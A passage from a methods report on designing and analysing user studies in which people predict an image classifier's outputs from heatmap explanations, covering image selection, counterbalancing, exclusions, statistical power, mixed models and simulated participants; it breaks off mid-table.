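A set with 50 percent errors is a poor picture of ordinary use, where a good classifier is usually right. This can change the verdict on an explanation as well as the size of its effect. Yang and colleagues report accuracy separately for correct and wrong outputs, so it is possible to estimate what their participants would have scored with other mixes:

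| Share of outputs that are correct | Without explanations | With heatmaps and examples | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% (as tested) | 50.1% | 55.6% | +5.5 |
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 |

(The published overall scores for the tested mix are slightly lower, 49.8 and 55.0 percent.) The explanations stop helping once the classifier is right on more than about 64 percent of the pictures. This calculation assumes that people would answer each kind of picture the same way whatever the mix, which is doubtful if they get feedback and notice how rare errors are. Still, an explanation can do better in a balanced test and yet make people worse at predicting the same classifier in everyday use. Whether that counts against the explanation depends on its purpose, since someone looking for faults in a classifier may accept a few false suspicions.

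Limiting the test to two classes also has drawbacks. Alqaraawi and colleagues did so because pilot participants got confused when the class kept changing and had no time to learn much about any one class. But someone using a classifier with 1,000 classes has to consider far more than two outputs. And if researchers choose a pair because the network confuses the two classes, as with the kit fox and the red fox, they learn little about pairs the network separates easily.

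Choosing pictures by hand can also favour one explanation method over another. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM and Occlusion suit the husky classifier because their coarse maps match a coarse feature, the background, while plain gradient saliency suits the fine detail of leaves. Sixt and colleagues deliberately gave their animals overlapping features to challenge existing methods, and Glasgow and colleagues picked pictures whose nearest neighbours often belonged to the other class. These choices are legitimate, but the results depend partly on the pictures chosen.

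### Fixing the selection in advance

Researchers can guard against unconscious favouritism by writing down a rule for choosing images before anyone looks at the explanations. Yang and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow because it hardly involves looking at the images. They ran the classifier on ImageNet and listed the 100 categories on which it was most accurate and the 100 on which it was least accurate. For each of these lists, they made another of the 100 categories most easily confused with those on it. They then drew 25 categories at random from each of the four lists. From the images whose true label and classifier output both fell within the selected categories, they randomly drew 50 that the classifier got right and 100 that it got wrong.

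For a two-class experiment with heatmaps, a similar rule could run as follows:

1. Choose the two classes by a stated criterion, such as the largest number of confusions in both directions.
2. Check the true labels of the candidate pictures without looking at the heatmaps, and discard any that are wrong. Among the 400 supposed errors that Shen and Huang used in their two experiments, 17 were probably mistakes in the labels and not in the classifier's output.
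3. Sort the remaining pictures into the four combinations of true class and output. If the test is to include only pictures with mid-range scores, apply the same limits to all four.
4. Draw equal numbers from each combination at random, for every session separately.
5. Show the chosen pictures to a few people who won't take part in the experiment, and ask them to name the true class.

The last step tests the assumption behind the formula at the start of this section. If these people's answers match the classifier's outputs on 60 percent of the pictures, they and the classifier are making some of the same mistakes, and prior knowledge alone can produce a score of 60 percent. For the leaves, the same check would show whether lay people really can't tell the two families apart.

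Sixt and colleagues and Baer and colleagues preregistered their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. A preregistration can also include the rule for selecting images. If researchers report participants' accuracy separately for the classifier's correct and wrong outputs, readers can work out how an explanation might perform with a classifier that makes fewer mistakes, as they can with Yang and colleagues' data.

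## Assigning conditions, ordering trials and screening participants

Most forward-prediction experiments use a between-participants design, in which each person sees only one condition. This avoids what psychologists call carry-over, the influence of an earlier condition on a later one. Suppose someone studies the husky classifier with Grad-CAM heatmaps and works out that it relies on snow. If they then study the same classifier with plain gradient saliency maps, they will predict its outputs well even if the new maps are useless, because they already know about the snow.

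Another advantage of this design, according to Colin and colleagues, is that other researchers can later test a new explanation method and compare it with the existing results without repeating the whole experiment. But this comparison lacks random assignment between the old conditions and the new one. If later crowd workers are more careful or more used to AI, the new method will look better than it is. Running a new baseline group at the same time would reveal such a shift.

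Carry-over is less of a problem when people only rate explanations. An ugly heatmap may make the next one look better, but it doesn't reveal the answer to a later question. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students each rated 60 heatmaps from three versions of a classifier, in random order and without knowing which version produced each heatmap.

### What comparing people with themselves would gain

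The alternative is a within-participants design, in which each person sees several conditions. Its attraction is the precision gained from comparing each person with themselves. Let $s$ be the typical spread of people's scores, $n$ the number of people in each condition and $\rho$ the correlation between a person's scores in two conditions. The standard error of the difference between the conditions, which measures its uncertainty, is

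$$SE_{\text{between}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad SE_{\text{within}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

In Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, $s$ was about 14 percentage points and $n$ about 30, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the difference between two separate groups. If the same 30 people had done both, and their scores in the two conditions had correlated at 0.5, the standard error would have been 2.6 points. At that correlation, 15 people who each see both conditions would give the same precision as 60 who each see one.

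The correlation is unlikely to be much higher than 0.5 in such a short test. If someone has a 70 percent chance of predicting each output correctly, their score will vary by about 10 percentage points by luck alone from one set of 21 predictions to the next. Luck therefore accounts for roughly half of the variance in people's scores, and it doesn't carry over from one condition to another.

### When each person can safely see several conditions

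A within-participants design is reasonably safe if each condition uses a new classifier or a new pair of classes. Knowing that one classifier relies on snow won't help a participant work out what another uses to separate two kinds of fox. Participants can still carry over more general lessons, such as the idea that a classifier may respond to the background.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues guarded against this risk even in their think-aloud study, where each of the 20 students saw two of the three displays (no explanation, unsigned bars or signed bars). They never put the display without explanations second, because by then the students would have learned from the explanations. This order was sensible for a study of reasoning strategies, but in a comparison of scores it would have given the explanations an unfair advantage, since participants would never have had practice before seeing the display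 without them.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026), another forward-simulation study, combined between-participant and within-participant designs, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did in their main experiment. Each participant learned from rules, weights or a combination of the two, and was then tested both with and without that explanation, so no one had to forget one explanation before learning from another.

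### A scheme for two explanations, two class pairs and two image sets

Suppose a researcher wants to compare Grad-CAM with plain gradient saliency, using the husky classifier and the fox classifier. Each participant completes two blocks of training and testing, with a different explanation and a different class pair in each. The researcher divides the pictures for each class pair into two sets. Some participants train on the first set and take the test on the second, and the others do the reverse.

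| Group | First block | Second block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Grad-CAM, huskies, train on A | Plain gradients, foxes, train on B |
| 2 | Plain gradients, huskies, train on B | Grad-CAM, foxes, train on A |
| 3 | Grad-CAM, foxes, train on B | Plain gradients, huskies, train on A |
| 4 | Plain gradients, foxes, train on A | Grad-CAM, huskies, train on B |

This is counterbalancing, which means varying the order and the pictures across participants so that neither always goes with the same condition. The explanations in the first two rows form a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The last two rows repeat the square with the class pairs reversed. Across all four groups, each explanation appears twice in each block, twice with each class pair and twice with each training set. Practice, an easy class pair or an easy set of pictures will therefore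 raise the average for both explanations equally, as long as these effects are additive.

The scheme can't answer every question equally well:

- **Does Grad-CAM help more with huskies than with foxes?** The answer depends on whether groups 1 and 4 have higher total scores than groups 2 and 3. Those groups contain different people, so the comparison loses the extra precision.
- **Does it matter which explanation comes first?** This depends on comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4. These groups also train on different pictures, so an effect of order would look the same as a difference in difficulty. The researcher could separate the two by adding four more groups with sets A and B swapped.

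Using only groups 1 and 2 would create a more basic problem. If the people in group 1 happened to be better at huskies and those in group 2 at foxes, Grad-CAM would look better even if the explanations were equally good. *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* (Richardson, 2018) describes this problem for any experiment with two conditions in two orders. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but researchers can't rule one out from the scores alone.

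Counterbalancing also fails to remove carry-over that is stronger in one direction than the other, which psychologists call asymmetrical transfer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score 80 percent with Grad-CAM and 65 percent with plain gradients in their first block. Those who start with Grad-CAM learn to look beyond the animal, which adds 10 points to their second-block score, while those who start with plain gradients gain nothing. Plain gradients then average 70 percent over the two blocks, and Grad-CAM's advantage shrinks from 15 points to 10. If each explanation had added 5 points to the next block, the difference would have stayed at 15. Comparing only the first blocks still gives the correct difference, but it turns the experiment back into a between-participants one.

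With more conditions, the sequence matters as well as the position. If a researcher rotates four methods through the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, method A comes immediately before B in three of the four. In the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each method immediately follows each of the others exactly once. Brooks, in *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*, calls this a balanced Latin square. Zeelenberg and Pecher (2014), in *A method for simultaneously counterbalancing condition order and assignment of stimulus materials*, give a method that also balances more distant carry-over and rotates the materials through the conditions. But four methods would need four class pairs, and a task that takes five to eight minutes for one condition could take half an hour.

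Researchers must also include the counterbalanced factors in their analysis. Richardson gives an invented example in which six people recall three prose passages, each under a different type of instruction. The effect of the instructions is not significant when the passages are left out of the analysis (p = .26), but it is clear when they are included (p < .001). This is because the passages differed greatly in difficulty, and leaving them out meant that this difference was treated as noise.

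### The order of pictures, classes and buttons

Even if each person sees only one condition, the order of the pictures can affect what they learn. If the first few training pictures all show huskies on grass and wolves on snow, a participant may decide that the classifier recognizes the animal and stop looking for another rule.

Baer and colleagues drew a new random order of pictures for every participant, in both training and the test. Researchers can instead show everyone the pictures in one fixed order, so that no group gets a more favorable sequence, but the result may then depend on that sequence. Random orders average out the effects of order but make individual scores more variable. Drawing 30 random orders and using each one once in every condition gives much of the benefit of both methods. If there are several training sessions, shuffling the pictures only within each session preserves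 its balance of correct and incorrect outputs.

Alqaraawi and colleagues gave every participant the same 14 test pictures. This is fair to all the conditions, but the result depends on very few pictures. Swapping the training and test sets for half the participants, as in the scheme above, doubles the number of test pictures without making anyone's task longer. It also reduces the risk that the test pictures happen to suit one explanation.

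If people see more than one condition, researchers usually avoid showing anyone the same picture twice. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* describes the usual solution in language research. One group sees the odd-numbered items in the first condition and the even-numbered items in the second, and another group sees the reverse, so every item appears in both conditions.

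Alqaraawi and colleagues kept the cat and horse pictures in separate blocks. Half of the participants started with cats and the other half with horses, so practice and fatigue affected both classes.

The positions of the response buttons should also vary between participants. If "wolf" is always on the left and participants tend to press the left button when unsure, they will appear to expect "wolf" more often than they do. The experimenter can put "wolf" on the left for half of the participants in each condition and on the right for the others. Each person should keep the same arrangement throughout, because switching would cause mistakes unrelated to the classifier.

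### The practice test, the quiz and the catch trials

Colin and colleagues gave priority to Mechanical Turk workers with a "Master" qualification or a long record of approved work, but they still screened them in three stages:

1. **Practice test.** Participants learned how to use heatmaps to work out a classifier's rule, then predicted its outputs for five cat pictures. The researchers excluded people who failed on these pictures at the first try.
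2. **Quiz.** Participants answered questions about the instructions, such as whether the AI always makes the correct prediction. They had to get every answer right the first time.
3. **Catch trials.** Each of the three test sessions included an extra picture that the participant had just seen in training. The classifier's output for it was still available on the screen, so anyone paying attention could copy the answer. One mistake on these three trials led to exclusion.

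A catch trial tests attention without requiring any understanding of the classifier. Requiring participants to pass three catch trials removes most people who guess, since a random guesser has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. It also removes some careful people, since a participant who accidentally presses the wrong button on 2 percent of trials has about a 6 percent chance of failing at least one.

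Across the three experiments, 1,150 people provided data. The researchers analysed data from 723 of them (242 for the huskies and wolves, 240 for the leaves and 241 for the foxes) and left out the other 427, or 37 percent.

Losses on this scale are not unusual in online experiments. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people who failed comprehension questions. *SketchXplain* (2026), a study of how quickly people can interpret visual explanations of facial expressions, recruited 466 people with high approval ratings, of whom only 176 passed.

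### How exclusions can bias a comparison

When participants are excluded matters more than how many are excluded. Colin and colleagues gave the practice test and quiz before assigning people to conditions, so exclusions at these stages can't favour one condition over another. They do affect whom the results apply to, because people who can learn a rule from heatmaps of cats may benefit more from heatmaps of huskies than the average person would.

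The practice also showed the baseline group how heatmaps reveal a classifier's rule. If this prompted them to look for cues beyond the animal, it may have raised the baseline score and made the explanations look less useful. Such carry-over can happen even though each person took part in only one condition of the main experiment.

The catch trials came after assignment, and exclusions at that stage can create a difference where none exists. Suppose heatmaps have no effect, and a researcher assigns 40 people to heatmaps and 40 to the baseline. In each group, 20 attentive people score 75 percent and 20 inattentive people score 50 percent. Now suppose a heatmap over the training picture makes it harder to recognize in the catch trial, so that 15 inattentive people fail with heatmaps but only 5 fail in the baseline:

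| | Heatmaps | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average before exclusions | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Attentive people remaining | 20 | 20 |
| Inattentive people remaining | 5 | 15 |
| Average after exclusions | 70.0% | 64.3% |

The heatmaps now appear to add almost 6 points. Final groups of similar size don't rule this out, because researchers can keep recruiting until each group is full. To judge the risk, readers need the number of people excluded from each condition after assignment.

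Excluding slow learners can also hide a real effect. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well. With fully accurate heatmaps, some participants reached high scores while others stayed near 50 percent. With the two least accurate kinds, nobody scored above 75 percent. Keeping only people who scored above 75 percent would have left nobody in those two groups, and a milder cut-off would have made the groups look more alike than they were. Poor predictions are part of the result, so they are not a good reason to exclude anyone.

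If a participant misunderstands some of the questions, researchers can be justified in excluding that person from only the analysis of those questions. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that two of their 64 participants had misunderstood the questions about which features the classifier used, so they left these two out of the analysis of features but kept them in the analysis of prediction accuracy.

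Preregistering the exclusion criteria prevents researchers from choosing them to suit the results. With three catch trials, for example, they could exclude people who fail at least one, at least two or all three, and also set a minimum completion time. If they try several rules after seeing the scores, they may settle on the one that makes heatmaps look most useful, perhaps without realizing it.

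Before assigning anyone to a condition, Baer and colleagues removed people who failed a comprehension check twice. None of the remaining participants met any of the preregistered exclusion criteria. Two people then withdrew from the group with the least accurate heatmaps, leaving 48 participants whose predictions were correct 52.5 percent of the time on average. Even if both had stayed and predicted every output correctly, the average would have been only 54.4 percent.

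Such a calculation is less reassuring when many people drop out or fail a catch trial. Researchers can also analyse everyone they assigned to a condition, including people who failed the catch trials. Keeping inattentive participants usually pulls the estimated effect towards zero, but it avoids excluding more of them from one group than another. If heatmaps help in both analyses, uneven exclusions are unlikely to explain the benefit.

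## How many participants, trials and images are needed

The sample sizes in a forward-prediction experiment are the number of people in each condition, the number of predictions each person makes, and the number of different pictures in the test. Thirty people making 21 predictions each and 90 people making seven each both give 630 answers, but the two experiments are not equally informative. If the test contains only a few pictures, researchers can't learn much about other pictures from either experiment.

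### What extra people and extra trials add

People's scores differ partly because some understand the classifier better and partly through luck. If $p$ is a person's true chance of predicting an output, $\sigma$ is the spread of $p$ across people and $T$ is the number of test trials, the variance of the observed scores is

$$s^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{T}$$

More trials shrink only the second term, but more people reduce the effect of both terms because the standard error of the difference between two groups of $n$ people is $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

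In Colin and colleagues' husky experiment, luck accounted for about half of the variance in scores, and the standard error was about 3.6 points. Doubling the trials per person from 21 to 42 would have lowered the standard error to about 3.1, while doubling the number of people from 30 to 60 would have lowered it to about 2.6. Even an unlimited number of trials per person would not have lowered it further than doubling the number of people.

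Adding trials can do little to reduce the spread of scores. In the experiment with graphs by Baer and colleagues, scores in the group with fully accurate heatmaps had a standard deviation of 23.7 points over 20 trials. Luck explains only about 15 percent of the variance in these scores, so doubling the trials would have reduced the standard deviation by less than one point.

### A power calculation

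Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. The smallest difference that two groups can detect with that power is approximately

$$\delta = (z_\alpha + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two groups' scores, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, and 1.96 for a two-tailed test.

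Baer and colleagues had to guess the standard deviation in advance. They assumed that people's scores would be spread evenly between 35 and 95 percent, which gives a standard deviation of $60/\sqrt{12}$, or 17.3 points. With 50 people per group, the formula becomes

$$\delta = (1.645 + 0.84) \times 17.3 \times \sqrt{2/50} \approx 8.6 \text{ points}$$

This matches the figure in their plan. A two-tailed test would have needed a difference of 9.7 points.

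The scores varied more than assumed. The standard deviation was 23.7 points with fully accurate heatmaps and 17.9 with 85 percent accurate ones. Using these values in the same formula raises the detectable difference to about 10.4 points. Detecting a difference of 8.6 points would have required about 74 people per group, and detecting the observed difference of 6.6 points would have required about 125.

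The assumption failed because a good explanation can increase the spread of scores. If half of a group finds the rule and predicts every output correctly while the other half guesses, the standard deviation over 20 trials is about 26 points, which would have been a safer value to plan with. In the groups with the least accurate heatmaps, nearly everyone scored close to 50 percent, and the standard deviations were only about 13 points. A pilot study with poor explanations, or none, can therefore lead researchers to underestimate how many participants the main experiment needs.

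### Thirty people and 21 predictions

Colin and colleagues wanted 30 people in each condition to guarantee "sufficient statistical power". The next table applies the formula to their design for several possible standard deviations. The values for the three sets of pictures are estimates from their published results. The last column allows for Tukey's test on eight groups, which raises $z_\alpha$ to about 3.06.

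| Assumption about the spread of scores | Standard deviation | Detectable difference, two-tailed | With Tukey's correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luck alone, if everyone predicts 60% of outputs | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Estimate for the huskies and wolves | 14 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| Estimate for the leaves | 10 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Estimate for the foxes | 11 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Baer and colleagues' planning value | 17.3 | 12.5 | 17.4 |

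(The leaves can fall below the first row because luck matters less when people are usually right. At 80 percent accuracy, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 8.7 points.)

Thirty people were enough to detect an effect like Grad-CAM's on the huskies, which was 20.9 points. They were too few to detect a gain of 5 points reliably. Ignoring the correction for multiple comparisons, the numbers needed in each group are:

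| Standard deviation | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 15 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 63 | 16 | 7 |
| 14 | 124 | 31 | 14 |
| 17.3 | 188 | 47 | 21 |

Halving the difference of interest quadruples the number of people. Tukey's correction for eight groups roughly doubles it again.

Researchers often overestimate how much a non-significant result rules out. On the fox images, participants trained with plain gradient saliency maps scored 0.1 points above the baseline group. With a standard deviation of 11 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to +5.7, or about 9 points either way after Tukey's correction. A benefit as large as Grad-CAM's on the husky images is therefore very unlikely, but the maps could still have raised scores by 4 or 5 points. Unless a gain of that size would be worthless, Colin and colleagues' conclusion that none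 of the methods are useful on the fox images is too strong.

### Why more people cannot replace more images

All of these calculations apply only to the pictures in the test. Researchers normally want to know whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier on pictures of the same kind in general, and the test contains only a sample of them. If a heatmap happens to be unusually clear on three of the 21 pictures, every participant benefits from the same coincidence. Recruiting a thousand more people would make the estimate for those 21 pictures more precise but would not remove the effect of the coincidence.

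Psychologists met this problem in research on language. An experiment might find that people remember one type of word better than another, when the result depends on the few words in the lists. Coleman raised the issue in 1964, and Herb Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) made it well known, according to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed, as if they were the only words of interest, and then draw conclusions about words in general.

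*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes the same mistake in studies of faces and of therapists. Researchers typically average each person's answers over all the stimuli and use a standard test to compare the averages. Averaging hides the variation between stimuli, so the test produces too many significant results that may not recur with other stimuli.

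The effect on a forward-prediction experiment is easy to calculate. Suppose both groups see the same $M$ test pictures, and the benefit of the heatmaps varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The standard error for conclusions about pictures in general is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{M}}$$

Some pictures are harder than others, but this cancels out because both groups see them. The term $\tau^2/M$ remains however many people take part.

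The table below uses a standard deviation of 14 points for people's scores and an invented value of 20 points for $\tau$. The third column shows the power to detect a true average benefit of 10 points. The last column shows how often a standard test of people's averages would report a significant effect if the heatmaps had no average benefit across all pictures of this kind.

| People per group | Different test pictures | Power for a 10-point benefit | False positives with the standard test |
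| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 21 | 42% | 21% |
| 300 | 21 | 60% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 21 | 63% | close to 100% |
| 30 | 84 | 66% | 9% |
| 60 | 84 | 85% | 13% |

When all participants see the same stimuli, adding participants raises power only towards a maximum, which can be low if there are few stimuli. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) proved this for a wide range of designs in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*. For example, in an experiment with 30 participants and 21 pictures, using four times as many pictures gives more power than recruiting an unlimited number of participants.

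The false-positive rate rises as more people take part, because the standard test becomes more sensitive to the peculiarities of the 21 pictures. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that the rate can reach at least ten times the intended level in extreme cases. These errors concern only the claim about pictures in general, and the difference on the 21 pictures themselves may still be real.

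An experiment can include more images without requiring more predictions from each participant. A researcher with 84 test images can divide them into four balanced sets of 21, show each participant one set, and use each set equally often in every condition. The researcher can also draw a new random set for each participant. Differences between the sets then add to the variation in participants' scores, so an ordinary comparison of group averages takes them into account. Drawing new sets requires a large supply of suitable images, which is hard to find if half of them must be images that a good classifier got wrong.

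Balancing the pictures by animal and classifier output also helps, because some of the variation in $\tau$ is predictable. For example, heatmaps of the husky classifier should help more with huskies on snow than with wolves on snow. If every set contains the same number of each, this difference no longer adds variation between sets.

Repeating an experiment with new people but the same images does not test whether the result holds for other images. *CRAFT* reused Colin and colleagues' three sets of images, which made its comparison with their methods fairer but gave no evidence about other images. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new stimuli as well as new people, and often more stimuli than in the original study.

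### A model with people and pictures

If everyone sees the same pictures, the analysis has to account for both kinds of sampling. Clark proposed modified $F$ tests that treat both the people and the words as samples, and Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model. "Mixed" means that the model includes fixed effects, such as the average benefit of the heatmaps, and random effects, which vary across the people and pictures in the sample. Since each prediction is either right or wrong, the usual choice is a logistic model, which describes the odds of a correct answer. For person $i$ and picture $j$,

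$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + u_i + v_j + w_j c_i$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the person predicts the output correctly, and $c_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ for someone who trained with heatmaps and $-\tfrac12$ for someone in the baseline condition. The other terms are:

- $\beta_0$, the overall level of performance
- $\beta_1$, the average benefit of the heatmaps
- $u_i$, how much better or worse this person is than average
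- $v_j$, how much easier or harder this picture is than average
- $w_j$, how much more or less the heatmaps help with this picture than with others

The model estimates the spread of each random effect, so the uncertainty about $\beta_1$ reflects the number of pictures as well as the number of people. The data need one row per prediction, so two groups of 30 people, with each person making 21 predictions, produce 1,260 rows. In the R package lme4, the formula is `correct ~ c + (1 | person) + (c | picture)`.

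Researchers sometimes include $v_j$ but leave out $w_j$. They are then assuming that the heatmaps help equally on every image, which brings back much of the overconfidence that the model should remove. If each person sees several conditions, the model also needs a term for how much the heatmaps help that person. Judd and colleagues explain that a between-participants experiment can't separate this effect from the person's general ability.

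The estimate of $\beta_1$ is a difference in log odds, which is hard to picture. Grad-CAM's rise from 61.6 to 82.5 percent correct predictions on the huskies corresponds to an estimate of 1.08, which means the odds of a correct prediction were about 2.9 times as high. Converting the estimate back to percentages before publishing makes the result clearer.

A mixed model can't make up for a poor sample of images. With 14 or 21 images, the estimate of how much the benefit varies from image to image will be rough. The usual model also assumes that people's abilities follow a bell curve, which is wrong if some people find the rule and others never do.

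### Showing that a difference is small

A difference may be non-significant because it is tiny or because the experiment was too small to detect it. Non-inferiority tests help distinguish the two cases. The researcher chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, and tests whether the data rule out a loss that large.

Baer and colleagues set their margin at 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. They combined this test with an ordinary test for any drop in accuracy, which gave four possible results:

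| | Data rule out a drop of 10 points or more | Data do not rule it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant drop | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| No significant drop | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

The study's plan gave the non-inferiority test 89 percent power if there was no true difference. With the standard deviations later observed in the two groups with the most accurate heatmaps, the power would have been about 78 percent. The comparison between those two groups was inconclusive.

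When the accuracy of the heatmaps fell from 85 to 70 percent, people's predictions worsened by 8.1 points, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 14.2. This counts as a "meaningful reduction" because the interval includes a drop of 10 points, but the label is too strong because the interval also includes a drop of only 2.

A floor effect can also make a non-inferiority test too easy to pass. Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the groups with 70 and 55 percent accurate heatmaps. The better of these groups predicted only 54.4 percent of the outputs correctly, so the other group would have had to score well below chance to fall 10 points behind. The test was almost certain to pass, so it doesn't show that the less accurate heatmaps were just as good.

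To support a claim that an explanation is useless, researchers can test whether the data exclude a gain large enough to matter. For plain gradient saliency on the foxes, assuming a standard deviation of about 11 points, the data easily exclude a gain of 10 points. A gain of 5 points is too close to the border of significance to call, because the standard deviation is only an estimate. If scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, as they did on the huskies, excluding a 5-point gain with 80 percent power takes about 97 people per group. Researchers have to choose the gain they want to exclude before they see the data, because afterward they could always pick one just outside the confidence interval.

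### When the average describes almost nobody

With fully accurate heatmaps, Baer and colleagues' participants predicted 69.0 percent of the outputs on average. Of the 51 participants, 23 scored at least 80 percent and many of the others stayed near 50, so the average does not represent a typical person's score. A simple two-group model nearly reproduces these results. If 42 percent of people can predict 95 percent of the outputs and everyone else guesses, the average is 69 and the standard deviation is 24.

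In such a case, an explanation that raises the average by 9 points may have helped one extra person in five discover the rule and done nothing for the rest. Another explanation might add 9 points to everyone's score. A company training all its staff to work with a classifier might prefer the explanation that helps everyone, while a developer who needs just one colleague to find the fault would prefer the one that helps some people discover the rule.

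Researchers should therefore show every participant's score and report how many people passed a threshold chosen in advance. Extra trials are most useful here because they make the threshold better at separating guessers from people who can predict the classifier's outputs. With seven trials and a threshold of six correct answers, about 6 percent of guessers pass, and about 15 percent of people who can predict 90 percent of the outputs fail. With 20 trials and a threshold of 16, those figures fall to about 0.6 and 4 percent.

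Comparing how many people find the rule still takes a large sample. With 50 people per group, an experiment has 80 percent power to distinguish a group in which 45 percent find the rule from one in which about 20 percent do, but not from one in which 35 percent do.

### What the experiments cost

Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one set of pictures costs about $50. Paying thirty people $1.40 each comes to $42, and the rest presumably covers the marketplace's fee. The estimate leaves out people who failed the screening. If all 1,150 participants received the full payment, the cost before fees was about $67 for each combination of condition and picture set.

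Larger samples are still affordable. Detecting a 5-point difference on the huskies would take about 124 people per group, which would cost roughly $1,400 for all eight conditions before fees and exclusions. Baer and colleagues paid 200 people £3 each for a task that took a median of just over 12 minutes. Finding and checking hundreds of suitable pictures may well cost more than paying the participants.

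Other studies of how people interpret neural networks have been much more expensive. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, report that an earlier experiment in which people judged individual neurons in image classifiers cost $12,000. They wanted to replace the human judges with a computer model.

### Simulated participants

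In the experiment that Klindt and colleagues imitated, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. The computer model makes this choice by comparing each new picture $x$ with the nine strongly activating pictures $x_1, \ldots, x_9$ and picking the one with the closest match:

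$$\text{score}(x) = \max_{k=1,\ldots,9} \text{sim}(x, x_k)$$

The similarity measure, LPIPS, compares an image network's responses to the two pictures. Klindt and colleagues checked whether the model picked the same pictures as people did. Agreement was at most 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was highest for neurons in the early layers, which respond to simple features, and lower in the later layers. The model was also right so often that its accuracy barely distinguished one neuron from another.

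This model would need major changes to take part in a forward-prediction experiment with heatmaps. It cannot combine a heatmap with a photograph, and it compares pictures without learning which features matter. The computer model in *CoAX* includes several strategies for using explanations, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues built it for short lists of numbers.

A second approach is to train another neural network as the participant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this for language classifiers. For each type of explanation, it trains a network of the same design as the original to predict the original's outputs, then subtracts the accuracy of a network trained without explanations from this network's accuracy. The networks also receive explanations during the test. The paper argues that this does not leak the outputs because the explanations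 only mark parts of the input, but the bird map from earlier in this report also only marks parts of the input, and it reveals every output. Even without leakage, the method measures what a neural network can extract from an explanation, which may be a pattern that no person would notice.

The newest approach, which *ConSim* proposed in 2025, uses large language models, which can read the same instructions and examples as people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated *ConSim*'s experiments on text classifiers with more kinds of explanation and found serious problems.

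The language models first received only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's outputs and no explanations. The test items were balanced so that the classifier was right on half of them, so always giving the true class would have scored 50 percent. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70 percent, which means they must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors. The same texts were evidently hard for both the language models and the classifiers.

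Adding explanations changed the language models' predictions only slightly. In one test with the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", one method's explanation used words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" for the classifier's concept of a dentist, and another's listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The average score was 71.2 percent with both methods. Telling the language models to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

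*ConSim* had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only revealed which class each label stood for. It beat every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this kind of leakage test, using more of the classifier's errors, and running several language models. Three of the four language models they tried gave similar results, but the fourth reversed the pattern.

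These findings come from text, and a language model that also accepts photographs might do better or worse with heatmaps. It would still recognize a husky, and it might make many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Finding out whether it can replace human participants requires testing both on the same task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes such a comparison for yes-or-no questions, with human participants and language models both predicting a chatbot's answers with and without its explanations.

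Participants simulated by a language model are useful before an experiment. If one can predict the classifier's outputs from the heatmaps alone, the heatmaps leak those outputs, and the researcher can fix this without paying anyone. Researchers could also use simulated participants to find images whose outputs are predictable without any training. They are a poor replacement for people in the main experiment when 30 people cost $50, because a thousand runs of the same model are closer to a thousand answers from one unusual participant than to a sample of a thousand people.

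## When heatmaps have helped people predict a classifier

Heatmaps helped people predict two of the three classifiers that Colin and colleagues tested. The table shows each attribution method's Utility score. A score is in bold if people who trained with that method predicted the classifier significantly better than the baseline group did.

| Attribution method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
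| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
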